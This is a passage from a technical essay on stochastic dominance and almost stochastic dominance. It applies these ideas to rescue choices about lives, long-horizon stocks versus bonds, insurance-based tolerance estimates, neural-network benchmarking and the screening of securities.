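Suppose $r(x)$ never exceeds some number $s$, and choose units so that the slope $u'$ equals 1 at ten lives. Above ten lives, the slope is then at least $e^{-s(x-10)}$, because it cannot fall any faster. Below ten lives, it is at most $e^{s(10-x)}$, for the same reason. The least favourable agent has exactly these slopes, which makes the first ten lives count for as much as possible and the other 990 for as little as possible. The larger rescue still wins if

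$$0.50\,\frac{1-e^{-990s}}{s} \;>\; 0.01\,\frac{e^{10s}-1}{s}.$$

Near the point where the two sides are equal, $e^{-990s}$ is far too small to matter. Without it, the condition becomes $e^{10s} < 51$, or

$$s < \frac{\ln 51}{10} \approx 0.393 \text{ per life}.$$

The full inequality also holds at lower values of $s$, so every risk-averse agent whose absolute risk aversion stays below about 0.39 per life prefers the larger rescue. Risk-seeking agents prefer it too, because the derivation uses no lower bound on $r(x)$.

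Caballé and Esteban prove that when second-order dominance does not rank two lotteries, and one is less likely to give the worst outcomes, all agents above a certain level of risk aversion prefer that one. For the rescues, their condition gives the same threshold of 0.393, so an agent whose risk aversion is at least that high everywhere chooses the smaller rescue instead.

Agents whose risk aversion is above the threshold at some numbers of lives saved and below it at others may prefer either rescue. If an agent's utility is the logarithm of one plus the number saved, their absolute risk aversion is 1 at zero lives and 1/11 at ten. They prefer the larger rescue, which has an expected utility of 3.45, against 1.22 for the smaller. Another agent's utility function is straight except for a kink at ten lives, after which each life adds less than 1/4,950 as much utility as each of the first ten.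 This agent prefers the smaller rescue.

A constant risk aversion of 0.393 is extreme. Each life adds about a third less utility than the one before, and the eleventh adds only 1/51 as much as the first. An agent with this risk aversion would rather save two people for certain than have an even chance of saving any number of people, however large. Even at 0.01 per life, an agent would rather save seventy people for certain than have an even chance of saving everyone on Earth. Agents can therefore be very cautious, stay within a bound of 0.39, and still be required to choose the larger rescue.

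The threshold also explains why a Laplace background needs a scale $\rho$ of about 2.5 lives, the reciprocal of 0.393, before the larger rescue first-order dominates. Far below the centre of that background, an option's chance of leaving the total under a given level is proportional to the expected value of $e^{-x/\rho}$, where $x$ is the number of lives the option saves. An agent with a constant risk aversion of $1/\rho$ minimises the same quantity, so the background has to be wide enough for that agent to prefer the larger rescue.

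### Breakeven points and curves that cross twice

Meyer and his co-authors devised their example to warn against testing every pair in this way, by finding the constant risk aversion at which an agent would switch from one option to the other. Every agent with constant positive risk aversion prefers lottery X to lottery Y. But an agent whose risk aversion is 0.1 below an outcome of 2.83 and 4 above it prefers Y, because most of the risk in Y lies below 2.83, where this agent hardly minds risk. This agent's risk aversion stays between 0.1 and 4, so Meyer's rule with those bounds leaves the pair unranked, although a check on constant values alone would eliminate Y.

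The reversal depends on the cumulative curves of X and Y crossing more than once. The curves of the rescues cross only once, at ten lives. For such cases, Meyer and colleagues cite a 1974 paper by Hammond on using constant risk aversion to sort the options.

McCarl (1990), in *Generalized Stochastic Dominance*, found both patterns in farm data. One pair of distributions whose curves cross once had a single breakeven value, with one distribution preferred below it and the other above. Two methods of preparing land for corn had two breakeven values, both in the risk-seeking range, and the till-plant method was preferable except between them. McCarl recommends looking for breakeven values when nothing is known about the decision-maker, because arbitrary bounds are little better than guesses. This advice suits the rescues because nobody has measured how risk-averse people should be about lives,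 but one can still ask whether 0.39 is a defensible answer.

### Orders between first and second

Second-order dominance ignores the preferences of anyone who would ever take a gamble with no average gain. This may be too strict even for money. Someone who has $5,000 and needs $10,000 for an operation could sensibly bet it all, double or nothing, on a fair coin toss. With targets like this in mind, Müller, Scarsini, Tsetlin and Winkler introduced a continuous range of rules in *Between First- and Second-Order Stochastic Dominance* (2016) for people who are mostly risk-averse but would not rule out every risk. Fishburn made an earlier attempt at orders between the whole-numbered ones in 1980, according to *A new class of nonparametric tests for second-order stochastic dominance* (2023).

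Azmoodeh and Hür (2023), in *Generalized Families of Fractional Stochastic Dominance*, restate the definition. Choose a number $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. $O$ dominates $P$ to the degree $1+\gamma$ if

$$\int_{-\infty}^{t}\bigl(F_P-F_O\bigr)_-\,dx \;\le\; \gamma\int_{-\infty}^{t}\bigl(F_P-F_O\bigr)_+\,dx \quad\text{for every } t.$$

The left side adds up $O$'s shortfalls up to $t$, and the integral on the right adds up its leads. When $\gamma = 0$, no shortfall is allowed, which is first-order dominance. When $\gamma = 1$, the leads only have to match the shortfalls, which is second-order dominance. For values between 0 and 1, the rule requires agreement among all agents whose utility function is never more than $1/\gamma$ times as steep at a higher level as at a lower one. For example, when $\gamma = 1/2$, an extra dollar at a higher level can matter up to twice as much as one at a lower level.

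The certain thousand's leads total 990 and its only shortfall is 0.01, so it dominates the long shot whenever $\gamma$ is at least 1/99,000. At that threshold, the rule is almost first-order dominance, because it leaves out only agents for whom some later life counts more than 99,000 times as much as an earlier one. Anyone who thinks lives have equal value can accept that restriction without being risk-averse.

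The fractional orders can't rank the rescues either, because they rank only pairs that second-order dominance also ranks. Azmoodeh and Hür extend the rule by letting $\gamma$ increase with the level of the outcome, which makes the rule stricter about shortfalls among the worst outcomes. But they prove that all these rules together rank only the pairs that second-order dominance ranks.

*Fractional Degree Stochastic Dominance* (Huang, Tzeng and Zhao 2020) fills the same gap by instead limiting how risk-seeking an agent can be. In the version in *Fractional Stochastic Dominance in Rank-dependent Utility and Cumulative Prospect Theory* (Mao and Wang 2022), an agent's absolute risk aversion must be at least $-(1/c-1)$, where $c$ runs from 0 for first-order dominance to 1 for second-order. The certain thousand then dominates the long shot when $c$ is at least about 0.18. At that value, the most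 risk-seeking agent permitted is one who values each additional life about a hundred times as much as the one before.

Unlike $\gamma$, $c$ has the drawback of depending on the unit of measurement, because absolute risk aversion is a rate per unit. Counting lives in tens instead of singly would change the required $c$ from 0.18 to about 0.02, though the choice would be the same. Mao, Wang and Zhao (2026) point out that there is no unique way to define the fractional orders. Each definition starts from a different condition on preferences, and many familiar utility functions satisfy several of these conditions.

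### Is risk aversion about lives justified?

In finance, risk aversion is an assumption about investors. An adviser who relies on it can be wrong about a particular client, but does not have to show that the client ought to be risk-averse. The assumption is controversial even as a description. Bruner (2008), in *Risk Aversion and Stochastic Dominance*, cites experiments from which Levy and Levy concluded that most people are not risk-averse. He replies that choices violating second-order dominance may be mistakes that do not reveal what people prefer. In choices about lives, such evidence would not settle whether to assume risk aversion, because the question is how an agent should choose.

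The familiar explanation of risk aversion about money is that an extra thousand dollars usually does less for a rich person than for a poor one. This explanation does not apply to saving lives, because the thousandth person rescued gains as much as the first. But valuing each rescue equally does not by itself imply risk neutrality, because the standard axioms leave the shape of the utility function open. A concave function can represent caution about risk without implying that some people matter less.

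The philosopher Lara Buchak defends a different kind of caution, in which a rational agent may give extra weight to the worse outcomes of a gamble without changing how much each outcome is worth. An agent could therefore count every life equally and still be risk-averse. Mao and Wang report that in rank-dependent utility theory, a close relative of Buchak's theory, an agent whose utility and weighting functions are both concave respects second-order dominance. A straight-line utility function counts as concave. But this does not make the smaller rescue seem more reasonable. To choose it while counting lives equally, an agent would have to give a 0.51 chance of success more than a hundred times the weight of a 0.50 chance.

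The main argument against assuming risk aversion comes from a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that the rescuer's preferences and each affected person's preferences satisfy the standard axioms, and that the rescuer is indifferent whenever everyone affected is indifferent. The rescuer's utility must then be a weighted sum of the individual utilities. If each person's survival has the same weight, the rescuer should maximise the expected number of survivors. Tarsney mentions theorems of this type as the most natural way to restrict risk attitudes within orthodox theory.

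To see why this is attractive, suppose a crew can either take a 50 percent chance of saving all of a thousand people or save 499 of them for certain, chosen at random. Each person has a 50 percent chance of survival under the first plan and a 49.9 percent chance under the second, so all thousand would prefer the first. A sufficiently risk-averse crew would choose the second, and it would be hard to explain to the people in danger whose interests that choice served.

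A defender of caution can reply that each person considers only their own chance of survival and ignores the possibility that everyone dies together. Losing a whole community might be worse than the same number of deaths spread across many places. That is plausible, but Tarsney stipulates that only the number of lives saved matters in his cases. Under that stipulation, the defender has to claim that a rescuer may be cautious on behalf of people who would all prefer the gamble. I know of no formal result that requires anyone to accept this claim, and Harsanyi's assumptions are strong enough that one could reject them.

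Whichever side is right about this, both risk-neutral and risk-averse agents prefer the certain thousand to the long shot. Ruling out the long shot requires only a ban on extreme risk-seeking, but ruling out the smaller rescue requires an upper limit on risk aversion. Second-order dominance assumes only a lower limit. An upper limit of 0.39 per life would be enough, and few defenders of caution would want to exceed it. But an agent who accepts the sufficiency claim would have to adopt that limit as a moral view, so the smaller rescue would be morally wrong but not irrational.

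## Stocks against bonds and the tolerance of small violations

An upper limit on risk aversion is one way to rule out the smaller rescue. Economists also have a more general method, which excludes extreme attitudes in both directions. *Preferred by "All" and Preferred by "Most" Decision Makers* (Leshno and Levy 2002) introduces it with a choice between one dollar for certain and a 0.99 chance of a million dollars. Leshno and Levy expect that everyone in any sample would take the gamble. But the gamble may pay nothing, so it does not dominate the dollar by either the first-order or the second-order test. An agent who gains utility from the first dollar and none from later dollars would prefer the certain dollar, and such an agent counts as risk-averse.

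Leshno and Levy propose a rule for "most" decision makers, which leaves out people like this without denying that they exist. Under this rule, *almost stochastic dominance*, one lottery ranks above another if it would dominate except for a violation that is small compared with the total difference between the two.

### The violation ratio

The size of a violation is an area on the graph of the two cumulative curves. Let $A^+$ be the area between the curves where $O$ has the better chance of exceeding a given level, and $A^-$ the area where $P$ does. The violation ratio of $O$ over $P$ is

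$$\varepsilon = \frac{A^-}{A^+ + A^-}.$$

A ratio of zero means that $O$ dominates $P$ outright. Since $A^+ - A^-$ is the difference between the averages, a ratio below one half means that $O$ has the higher average. $O$ almost dominates $P$ if the ratio is no greater than some chosen tolerance, which Leshno and Levy require to be below one half.

For the rescues, the two areas are 495 and 0.1, the same numbers that Tarsney's theorem about background uncertainty compares, so the larger rescue has a violation ratio of 0.1/495.1, or about 0.0002. The larger rescue would fully dominate if it saved ten people in one percentage point of the cases in which it now saves no one. That correction would raise its average by only a tenth of a life, which is the numerator of the ratio. For the million-dollar gamble, the ratio is about one in a hundred million.

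Each tolerance corresponds to a limit on how much marginal utility, the utility of one more unit, may vary. Leshno and Levy prove that $O$ almost dominates $P$ at tolerance $\varepsilon$ if and only if $O$ has at least as high an expected utility for every agent who satisfies

$$\max u'(x) \;\le\; \left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon}-1\right)\min u'(x).$$

The proof, like Meyer's test, uses the agent least favourable to $O$, who has the highest permitted marginal utility wherever $O$ falls short and the lowest wherever it leads. For this agent, $O$'s advantage in expected utility is $A^+\min u' - A^-\max u'$, which is negative only if the highest marginal utility is more than $A^+/A^-$ times the lowest. This ratio equals $1/\varepsilon - 1$, where $\varepsilon$ is the violation ratio.

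For the rescues, the factor is 4,950. An agent prefers the smaller rescue only if their marginal utility over the first ten lives is, on average, more than 4,950 times their marginal utility over the rest. Anyone whose marginal utility varies by a smaller factor must prefer the larger rescue, and many people whose marginal utility varies more also prefer it. For example, an agent with a constant absolute risk aversion of 0.01 per life prefers the larger rescue, even though their marginal utility falls by a factor of about 22,000 between no lives and a thousand.

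In Tarsney's theorem, the background's probability density takes the place of marginal utility. But the theorem requires the agent to be uncertain about other things of value, whereas almost dominance also applies when the agent is certain about everything else.

### Do stocks win in the long run?

Leshno and Levy wanted to settle a dispute about long-term investing. Financial advisers commonly tell people to hold more stocks if they have many years to invest, arguing that good and bad years offset each other. The economist Paul Samuelson and other academics replied that no horizon is long enough to make stocks dominate bonds.

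In Leshno and Levy's example, stocks return 5 percent with probability 0.1 and 12 percent with probability 0.9. Bonds return 7 percent with probability 0.4 and 9 percent with probability 0.6. Returns in different periods are independent. However many periods pass, the worst possible result for stocks is worse than the worst for bonds, so stocks never dominate. But the probability that stocks end up ahead approaches 1, and the violation ratio shrinks:

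| Number of periods | Violation ratio of stocks over bonds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.095 |
| 2 | 0.063 |
| 5 | 0.020 |
| 10 | 0.005 |
| 50 | 0.00000054 |

These ratios do not match the printed returns. Over one period, stocks fall short by 0.1 across two percentage points of return, an area of 0.2, and lead by an area of 3.3, so the ratio is 0.2/3.5, or 0.057. Over two periods it falls to 0.006. The ratio falls on either set of figures, and Leshno and Levy conclude that "most" investors should prefer stocks if their horizon is long enough. An adviser could fix a tolerance, such as 0.005, and look up the smallest share of stocks that meets it at each horizon.

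Samuelson's objection concerns investors with constant relative risk aversion, whose marginal utility falls by a fixed percentage for each one percent increase in wealth. Many of these investors have a utility function of the form $w^a/a$, where $w$ is final wealth. Final wealth is the product of the returns in each period, so with independent returns $R$,

$$E[(R_1R_2\cdots R_n)^a] = \bigl(E[R^a]\bigr)^n.$$

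If such an investor prefers bonds for one period, they will also prefer them for fifty. Over more periods, the chance that stocks do worse than bonds becomes tiny, but the losses in those cases grow enough to keep the ranking the same.

Leshno and Levy accept the mathematics and call such preferences extreme, though they admit that this is "rather subjective". Their description is reasonable in their own example, where an investor would need a relative risk aversion of about 87 to prefer the bonds. Their remark that the group of "most" investors grows towards "all" is more misleading. A lower violation ratio allows marginal utility to vary more, but a longer horizon also widens the range of final wealth. After one period the best result from stocks is 1.07 times the worst, and after fifty it is 25 times the worst. An investor with a relative risk aversion of 90 never joins the group, because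 their marginal utility varies by a factor of about 330 over the first range and more than $10^{125}$ over the second.

Later work on market data has not removed the difficulty. Bali, Demirtas and colleagues, in *Bonds versus stocks*, report that almost dominance supports the usual advice to hold more stocks when the horizon is long. Levy (2016), in *Aging population, retirement, and risk taking*, claims that the portfolio with the highest geometric mean return, in practice a stock portfolio, almost dominates other strategies at horizons of thirty years or more, and that in the limit every investor whose marginal utility has an upper bound prefers it. According to *Comment on “aging population, retirement, and risk taking”* (2020), this limit result holds only if marginal utility also has a lower bound above zero, which many commonly accepted preferences lack. For some standard preferences,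 the best mix shifts towards bonds as the horizon lengthens.

*Stocks versus bonds for the long run* keeps the ordinary test of first-order dominance but adds a riskless asset to the options. It finds that, with a long enough horizon, every mix of bonds and the riskless asset is dominated by some mix of stocks and the riskless asset. This result doesn't require deciding which investors are extreme, but it concerns a wider choice than the one between stocks and bonds alone.

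### A mistake in the second-order version

Leshno and Levy also defined almost second-order dominance for risk-averse agents, which tolerates slightly negative running totals. In their example, one investment is equally likely to pay 9, 15, 30 or a million, and another is equally likely to pay 5, 20, 25 or 30. The first has a running total of −0.25 at 20, which rules out second-order dominance even though the total later rises to about 250,000.

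To fix this, they measured the violation only where the first lottery is falling behind and its running total is already negative. They claimed a second-order theorem like the first-order one, with a limit on how much the second derivative of the utility function may vary. Tzeng, Huang and Shih (2013), in *Revisiting Almost Second-Degree Stochastic Dominance*, confirmed the first-order theorem but found a counterexample to the second-order one.

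In the counterexample, lottery A pays 2 with probability 3/4 and 5 with probability 1/4. Lottery B pays 1 with probability 1/4 and 3 with probability 3/4. A has the higher average, 2.75 against 2.5. The running total of A's advantage is positive at first, reaches zero at 2.5, drops to −1/4 at 3 and returns to zero at 4. Under Leshno and Levy's definition, the violation is only the area between 2.5 and 3, where the running total is negative and still falling. That area is 1/4, and the total area between the two cumulative distributions is 5/4, so the ratio is 0.2. By their theorem, every risk-averse agent whose utility function has a second derivative that varies by a factor of no more than 4 should like A at least as much as B.

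Tzeng and his co-authors construct an agent who satisfies this condition and still prefers B. The agent's marginal utility falls by 1 per unit up to 2.5, by 4 per unit from 2.5 to 4, and by 1 per unit after that. A's expected utility is 3/16 lower than B's. The original definition fails because it leaves out the range from 3 to 4, where A is catching up but its running total is still negative. That range matters because it falls within the interval where this agent's marginal utility falls fastest.

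The repaired definition measures areas under the running total itself. In the counterexample, the negative area is 3/16 out of a total of 1/2. That ratio of 0.375 allows the second derivative to vary by a factor of at most 5/3, so the rule no longer covers the agent who prefers B. Tzeng and colleagues prove the corrected theorem for this order and all higher ones.

Guo, Zhu and colleagues point out in *A note on almost stochastic dominance* that the repair loses a guarantee of the original definition, that lotteries ranked by the first-order rule keep that ranking under the second-order rule. Suppose one lottery pays 100 with probability 0.9 and nothing otherwise, and another pays 99 with probability 0.9 and 1 otherwise. The first has a first-order violation ratio of 0.1. Its running total, however, stays negative from 0 to just above 99, so its repaired second-order ratio is about 0.97.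 This happens because the two rules exclude different people. A limit on how much the second derivative varies still admits a risk-averse agent whose marginal utility falls almost to zero by 99, so that the extra unit at the top is nearly worthless to them.

A later version, in *Almost Stochastic Dominance for Most Risk-Averse Decision Makers*, also excludes extremely risk-averse utility functions. It can rank some options when only their means and variances are known.

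### Estimating a tolerance from people's choices

None of these theorems gives a value for the tolerance. Leshno and Levy write that it is "determined subjectively" and suggest an experiment to find it. Subjects would choose between two lotteries, neither of which dominates the other, and the experimenter would raise the top prize of one until, say, 95 percent of subjects chose it. The violation ratio at that point would be the tolerance.

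Levy, Leshno and Leibovitch (2010) studied the violations people tolerate, using the choices of 400 subjects. *Make Almost Stochastic Dominance really Almost* (Guo, Wong and Zhu, 2013) describes the approach as finding the largest violation each subject will allow, then checking whether the actual violation is smaller than every subject's limit. The size of the payoffs and the structure of the lotteries made almost no difference to the results. The study is useful evidence about how people choose between sums of money in an experiment, but weak evidence about how they would choose between prizes far larger than any experimenter can offer.

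Huang, Kan and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating the Critical Parameter in Almost Stochastic Dominance from Insurance Deductibles*, used real purchases of car theft insurance. A customer who chooses a low deductible pays a higher premium to lose less if a thief takes the car. If that choice is sensible, the tolerance cannot be so high that the cheaper policy almost dominates. The purchases therefore set an upper limit on the tolerance:

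| Share of low-deductible customers whose choice must count as sensible | Highest acceptable violation ratio | Permitted variation in marginal utility |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.0014 | about 710-fold |
| 99 percent | 0.0405 | about 24-fold |
| 95 percent | 0.0732 | about 13-fold |

The last column applies the first-order formula to their estimates. Leaving out one customer in a hundred raises the tolerance almost thirtyfold, so the tolerance depends heavily on how many customers "most" covers. The larger rescue has a ratio of 0.0002, which is below all three limits. Anyone willing to apply even the strictest limit from car insurance to lives would have to choose the larger rescue.

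### Comparing neural networks and language models

Machine learning researchers also use violation ratios, to compare neural networks. Training a neural network involves random choices, such as its starting weights and the order of the training examples, so the same method produces different scores in different runs. *Deep Dominance* (Dror, Shlomov and Reichart, 2019) argues that researchers should compare whole distributions of scores, because single scores may only reflect the best models that someone happened to train.

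They use a version of the ratio from del Barrio and colleagues, which compares the two models' quantiles. The quantile $F^{-1}(t)$ is the score that a share $t$ of a model's runs does not exceed. The ratio adds up the squared gaps where the first model's quantile is lower and divides by the total of all squared gaps:

$$\varepsilon_{W_2}(F,G) = \frac{\int_{F^{-1}<G^{-1}}\bigl(F^{-1}(t)-G^{-1}(t)\bigr)^2\,dt}{\int_0^1\bigl(F^{-1}(t)-G^{-1}(t)\bigr)^2\,dt}.$$

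Because each model has only a limited number of runs, the test adds an allowance for sampling error. The first model counts as better if the result is below 0.5.

Dror and colleagues applied the new test to 510 earlier comparisons between models that label words in a text. Strict stochastic dominance picked a winner in 0.98 percent of them. A rule that required both a higher mean and a smaller spread picked one in 49.01 percent, and the new test picked one in all of them.

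The last figure is less impressive than it looks, because the ratios in the two directions always add up to one, so one of them must be below 0.5 unless they are tied. This may not hold after the allowance for sampling error, although Dror and colleagues say it does. At the usual significance levels, their formula adds the allowance in both directions, so both results could be above 0.5 when there are few runs or the models are close.

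Squaring the gaps can also change which model wins. Suppose one model always scores 2, while another scores 12 in a tenth of its runs and 0 in the rest. The second model has the lower average, 1.2, but its ratio is only 3.6/13.6, or 0.26, because squaring makes one large gap outweigh many small ones. With enough runs, the test would declare it better. Under Leshno and Levy's unsquared ratio, a model with a lower average cannot win.

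Dror and colleagues publish the ratio with the verdict, as a measure of confidence, and later users can apply a stricter standard. The software package described in *deep-significance* (2022) reports an upper bound on the ratio at a chosen confidence level. *NeuralSolver* (2024), a paper on networks that learn algorithms, claims dominance only when that bound is zero, and corrects for the number of comparisons.

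*Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (2023) extends the method to many models at once. It computes violation ratios for every pair of language models, estimates their variance by resampling the scores, and tests each pair at a confidence level adjusted for the number of pairs. A Borda count then ranks the models by their number of wins. A conventional cut-off does little harm in such a ranking if the ratios are also published, because readers can apply a different one, but a rule about what an agent must choose needs a stronger justification than convention.

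### A tiny chance of $10^{52}$ lives

Suppose an agent can save one life for certain or take a long shot that saves $10^{52}$ lives with probability $10^{-30}$. Neither option dominates. The long shot is almost certain to save no one, so it falls short by nearly 1 at the first life. At every later life, up to $10^{52}$, it leads by $10^{-30}$. Its violation ratio is therefore

$$\varepsilon \approx \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-30}\times 10^{52}} \approx 10^{-22}.$$

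Any tolerance above that figure requires the agent to let one person die for a gamble that will almost certainly fail, whereas stochastic dominance alone allows the agent to refuse it.

A stricter tolerance will not separate this case from the rescues. The violation in the long shot is about $2\times10^{18}$ times smaller than the violation in the larger rescue, so every tolerance that rules out the smaller rescue also requires the long shot. Setting the tolerance below $10^{-22}$ and giving up on the rescues does not help either, because a bigger prize would lower the ratio again. With a probability $p$ of saving $N$ people, the ratio is roughly $1/(pN)$. At a tolerance just high enough for the rescues, an agent facing a probability of $10^{-30}$ would have to give up the certain life once the prize reached about $5\times10^{33}$ lives. Every fixed tolerance is therefore reckless in Beckstead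 and Thomas's sense.

This is because, at the tolerance needed for the rescues, the limit on marginal utility requires every additional life to add at least 1/4,950 as much utility as any other, no matter how many people are already safe. Utility is then unbounded, so a large enough prize justifies a gamble however small the chance of winning. The rule therefore excludes every agent with a bounded utility function once the stakes are high enough, and those are the agents best placed to refuse such gambles.

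Some of the excluded agents are ordinary, such as the agent with logarithmic utility, who prefers the larger rescue. This agent's marginal utility varies by a factor of 1,001 between no lives and a thousand, well within the limit of 4,950. It varies by a factor of about $10^{52}$ between no lives and $10^{52}$, far outside the limit of $10^{22}$ set by the long shot's ratio. The agent refuses the long shot, which has an expected utility of about $10^{-28}$ against 0.69 for the certain life. It is odd to call this person reasonable in the first choice and extreme in the second when they have the same utility function in both.

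Background uncertainty handles the long shot differently, since below a certain probability no prize is large enough to produce dominance.

### Can any threshold be justified?

Leshno and Levy criticise Meyer's limits on risk aversion because nothing in his approach shows what the limits should be. The same complaint applies to their own tolerance. Requiring only that it be below one half hardly restricts it, since any two lotteries with different averages can be ranked using some tolerance in that range. Guo, Wong and Zhu therefore insist on a tolerance much smaller than one half, but they offer 5 percent only as an example and leave the choice to users.

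The word "most" does not supply a threshold either. There are infinitely many utility functions and no obvious way to count them, so "most" has to refer to actual people. A survey can then show how large a violation people accept, which may be enough for an adviser who wants to predict what clients will choose. But a person who prefers the smaller rescue is not irrational just because 400 experimental subjects would disagree.

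Arguing instead from the equal value of lives proves either too little or too much. Every life counts equally, so it seems absurd for an agent's marginal utility to be 4,950 times higher for some lives than for others. But if equal value is compatible with caution about risk, as the standard axioms allow, it does not determine how much caution is too much. If it rules out such caution, marginal utility has to be constant, and the tolerance should be just below one half. The agent would then maximise the expected number of lives saved, including in the long shot.

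The ratio also depends on how one measures value, because it uses the distances between outcomes. Ordinary dominance uses only their ranking, so stretching or compressing the scale doesn't affect it. If value were the logarithm of one plus the number of lives, the larger rescue would have a ratio of 0.0105, about fifty times as high as before. The number of lives is a natural scale when nothing else matters, but there is no equally natural scale for comparing, for example, a longer life with a better one.

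A defender can still say that a vague boundary is better than none. Nobody can state the exact number of grains that make a heap, yet some piles of sand clearly are heaps. Likewise, the certain dollar is clearly a bad choice even if nobody can state the exact tolerance that rules it out. That seems right for modest stakes. Someone could reasonably adopt a tolerance of 0.001 for choices about up to a few thousand lives, and defend it by asking whether any sensible person's marginal utility varies a thousandfold over that range. The defence gets weaker as the range widens, because a thousandfold variation between the first life and the $10^{52}$th is not strange. The tolerance would have to shrink as the stakes grew, and deciding how fast would require a view about which utility functions are reasonable over the whole range, which almost dominance was supposed to make unnecessary.

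## How many securities dominance screens out

Every rule that goes beyond stochastic dominance relies on a judgement about risk that someone could reject. That judgement would matter less if dominance alone ruled out most of the options in an ordinary choice. Investment is a good place to check because there are many options and their past results are public. Early studies such as *Relative Effectiveness of Efficiency Criteria for Portfolio Selection* (Levy and Hanoch, 1970) and *Stochastic Dominance vs. Mean-Variance Portfolio Analysis* (Porter and Gaumnitz, 1972) compared dominance with other ways of shortening a long list of investments. Finance researchers call the remaining investments the efficient set.

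Haim Levy, in *The Empirical Studies* (1998), judges a screening rule by how little it assumes and how much it shortens the list of securities. First-order dominance assumes the least, but Levy warns that its efficient set may be almost as large as the original list.

### How one bad year blocks dominance

Suppose two funds each have five years of returns, and an investor treats each year as equally likely to recur. The investor can test for first-order dominance by sorting each fund's returns from worst to best and comparing them rank by rank. One fund dominates the other if its return is higher at some ranks and lower at none.

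| Annual return, percent | Worst | Second | Third | Fourth | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund O | −12 | 6 | 11 | 15 | 24 |
| Fund P | −11 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 13 |

Fund O returned 8.8 percent a year on average and Fund P 3.6 percent. O is well ahead at four ranks, but its worst year was one point worse than P's, so O does not dominate P. With sixty months of data there would be sixty ranks, and a shortfall at any of them would rule out dominance.

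Assuming risk aversion does not help, because O's running total, like the larger rescue's, starts out negative. Mark Cochran, in his survey *Stochastic Dominance: The State of the Art in Agricultural Economics*, calls this the "infamous left-hand tail problem". He says it arises because second-order dominance includes agents who look only at the worst possible outcome.

The problem is common because investments with higher average returns usually also vary more. If two stocks have normally distributed returns with different standard deviations, their cumulative curves always cross, because the more variable stock has a higher chance of a sufficiently low return. So neither can first-order dominate the other, whatever their averages.

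### Counts from stocks and farms

*Clustering based on Stochastic Dominance with application for risk averters and risk seekers* (2026) applies dominance to two groups of stocks. It reports no obvious first-order dominance among 76 members of the CSI 100, an index of large Chinese companies, so all 76 went on to the second-order comparison. That comparison also separated them rather poorly.

The American stocks, from the NASDAQ exchange, gave a clearer result. The study sorted them into 20 clusters, compared the clusters' centres for first-order dominance, and dropped four clusters as a result, leaving 75 stocks. This is only a rough count of undominated stocks, because a stock may be undominated even if its cluster's centre is dominated, and vice versa.

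Adding assumptions about risk helps less as the list grows. *On the Relative Effectiveness of Stochastic Dominance Rules* (1977) tests a refinement of third-order dominance for investors whose absolute risk aversion falls as they get richer. The refinement removed a smaller percentage of the third-order survivors from a list of 1,000 portfolios than from a typical list of 100. The paper attributes this to the left-tail problem, which became more common as the list grew. A likely reason is that in a long list some other portfolio dominates almost every mediocre one, and those that survive despite a low average do so because their worst result is slightly better.

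Agricultural economists have measured something more informative than the number of survivors, namely how often a rule agrees with people's own preferences. A rule can fail by ranking two options wrongly or by leaving them unranked when people do prefer one. Cochran reports the rates that King and Robison found in 1981 for second-order dominance and for Meyer's rule, which sets limits on risk aversion:

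| Rule | Wrong rankings | Missed preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Second-order dominance | 2 percent | 93 percent |
| Meyer's rule, wide limits | 2 percent | 91 percent |
| Meyer's rule, narrow limits | 28 percent | 9 percent |

Second-order dominance was rarely wrong, but it missed nearly all of people's preferences. First-order dominance ranks even fewer pairs. Narrowing the limits on risk aversion recovered most of the missing preferences, but it produced a wrong ranking in more than a quarter of cases. Cochran thinks most farmers' risk aversion lies between −0.0002 and 0.0015 per dollar of annual after-tax income. At the upper end, the value of an extra dollar to the farmer halves with every $460 or so of additional income, so even this range covers very different people.

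These comparisons treat each investment or farming method as the agent's only source of uncertainty. If the agent is also uncertain about other things, such as wages, dominance could rank more pairs. The effect is hard to estimate for stocks because wages and share prices often fall together and so are not independent.

### Prices and the make-up of the list

The share of options that survives a screening depends on which options the researcher lists. If a copy of each of the 76 Chinese stocks were added with a one percent fee, each original would dominate its copy. At least half of the new list would be screened out, yet an investor would have as many sensible choices as before. A researcher who lists every conceivable option will therefore find many more dominated ones than a researcher who lists only plausible options.

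Some lists have already been filtered before anyone applies dominance. *Testing the Predictive Power of Ex‐Post Efficient Portfolios* uses the hundred mutual funds that operated continuously from 1959 to 1980. This excludes funds that did badly and closed in those years, which would have been the easiest to dominate.

Price changes also remove the clearest cases of dominance. If investors could see that one share would dominate another, they would sell the worse share until its price fell far enough to improve its future returns. Finding little dominance among traded stocks is therefore better evidence about how markets work than about the power of the test. Farming methods and medical treatments have no market price to adjust, so a clearly dominated one can remain among the options for years.

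Dominance can still be useful for comparing a whole class of investments with a benchmark. In *Stochastic Dominance and Mutual Fund Performance*, Joy and Porter (1974) applied first-, second- and third-order dominance to American mutual funds and concluded that the funds did worse for investors than the market between 1954 and 1963.

### Dominance by luck

Levy and Hanoch assume that investors know the full distribution of returns. In practice investors have only a record of past returns, and chance variation in that record can make one security appear to dominate another when it doesn't, or hide dominance that exists.

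Suppose two funds have exactly the same true distribution, and their returns are independent. Neither is better. But if each has $T$ observed returns, the chance that the first fund's sorted returns are higher at every rank is

$$\frac{1}{T+1}.$$

With sixty months of data, the chance that a given fund appears to dominate another equally good fund is 1 in 61. Among a hundred such funds, one would appear to dominate the other in about 160 of the 4,950 pairs, and each fund would have 1.6 apparent dominators on average. With only ten annual returns each, the average rises to nine, so screening would remove much of the list even though all the funds are equally good. Real funds move together, which changes these figures, but there is still reason to doubt a short list of undominated funds if it is based on only a few returns.

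Luck can also hide dominance. Suppose two funds have independent monthly returns that follow Laplace distributions with a standard deviation of five percentage points, but one fund's distribution is shifted up by a full point, which is a huge advantage. The better fund still has about a 43 percent chance of having a worse worst month than the other, which is enough to block dominance in the record. A longer record hardly helps, because it gives both funds more chances of a very bad month.

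Data can also fail to show a real crossing. Suppose two stocks have normally distributed returns, one with an average of 10 percent and a standard deviation of 10, the other with an average of 2 percent and a standard deviation of 9. Their true cumulative distributions cross at a return of −70 percent, eight standard deviations below each average. Neither stock dominates, but no investor could collect enough returns in a lifetime to detect the crossing.

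Statistical tests check whether a pattern in the record is larger than luck would explain. If one fund's worst month out of sixty was lower than the other's, the curves differ by 1/60, or about 0.017, between those two returns. The standard error of that difference is also about 0.017, so a test would not treat the crossing as good evidence against dominance. A test that compares the curves at only a few returns can also miss a crossing that lies between them.

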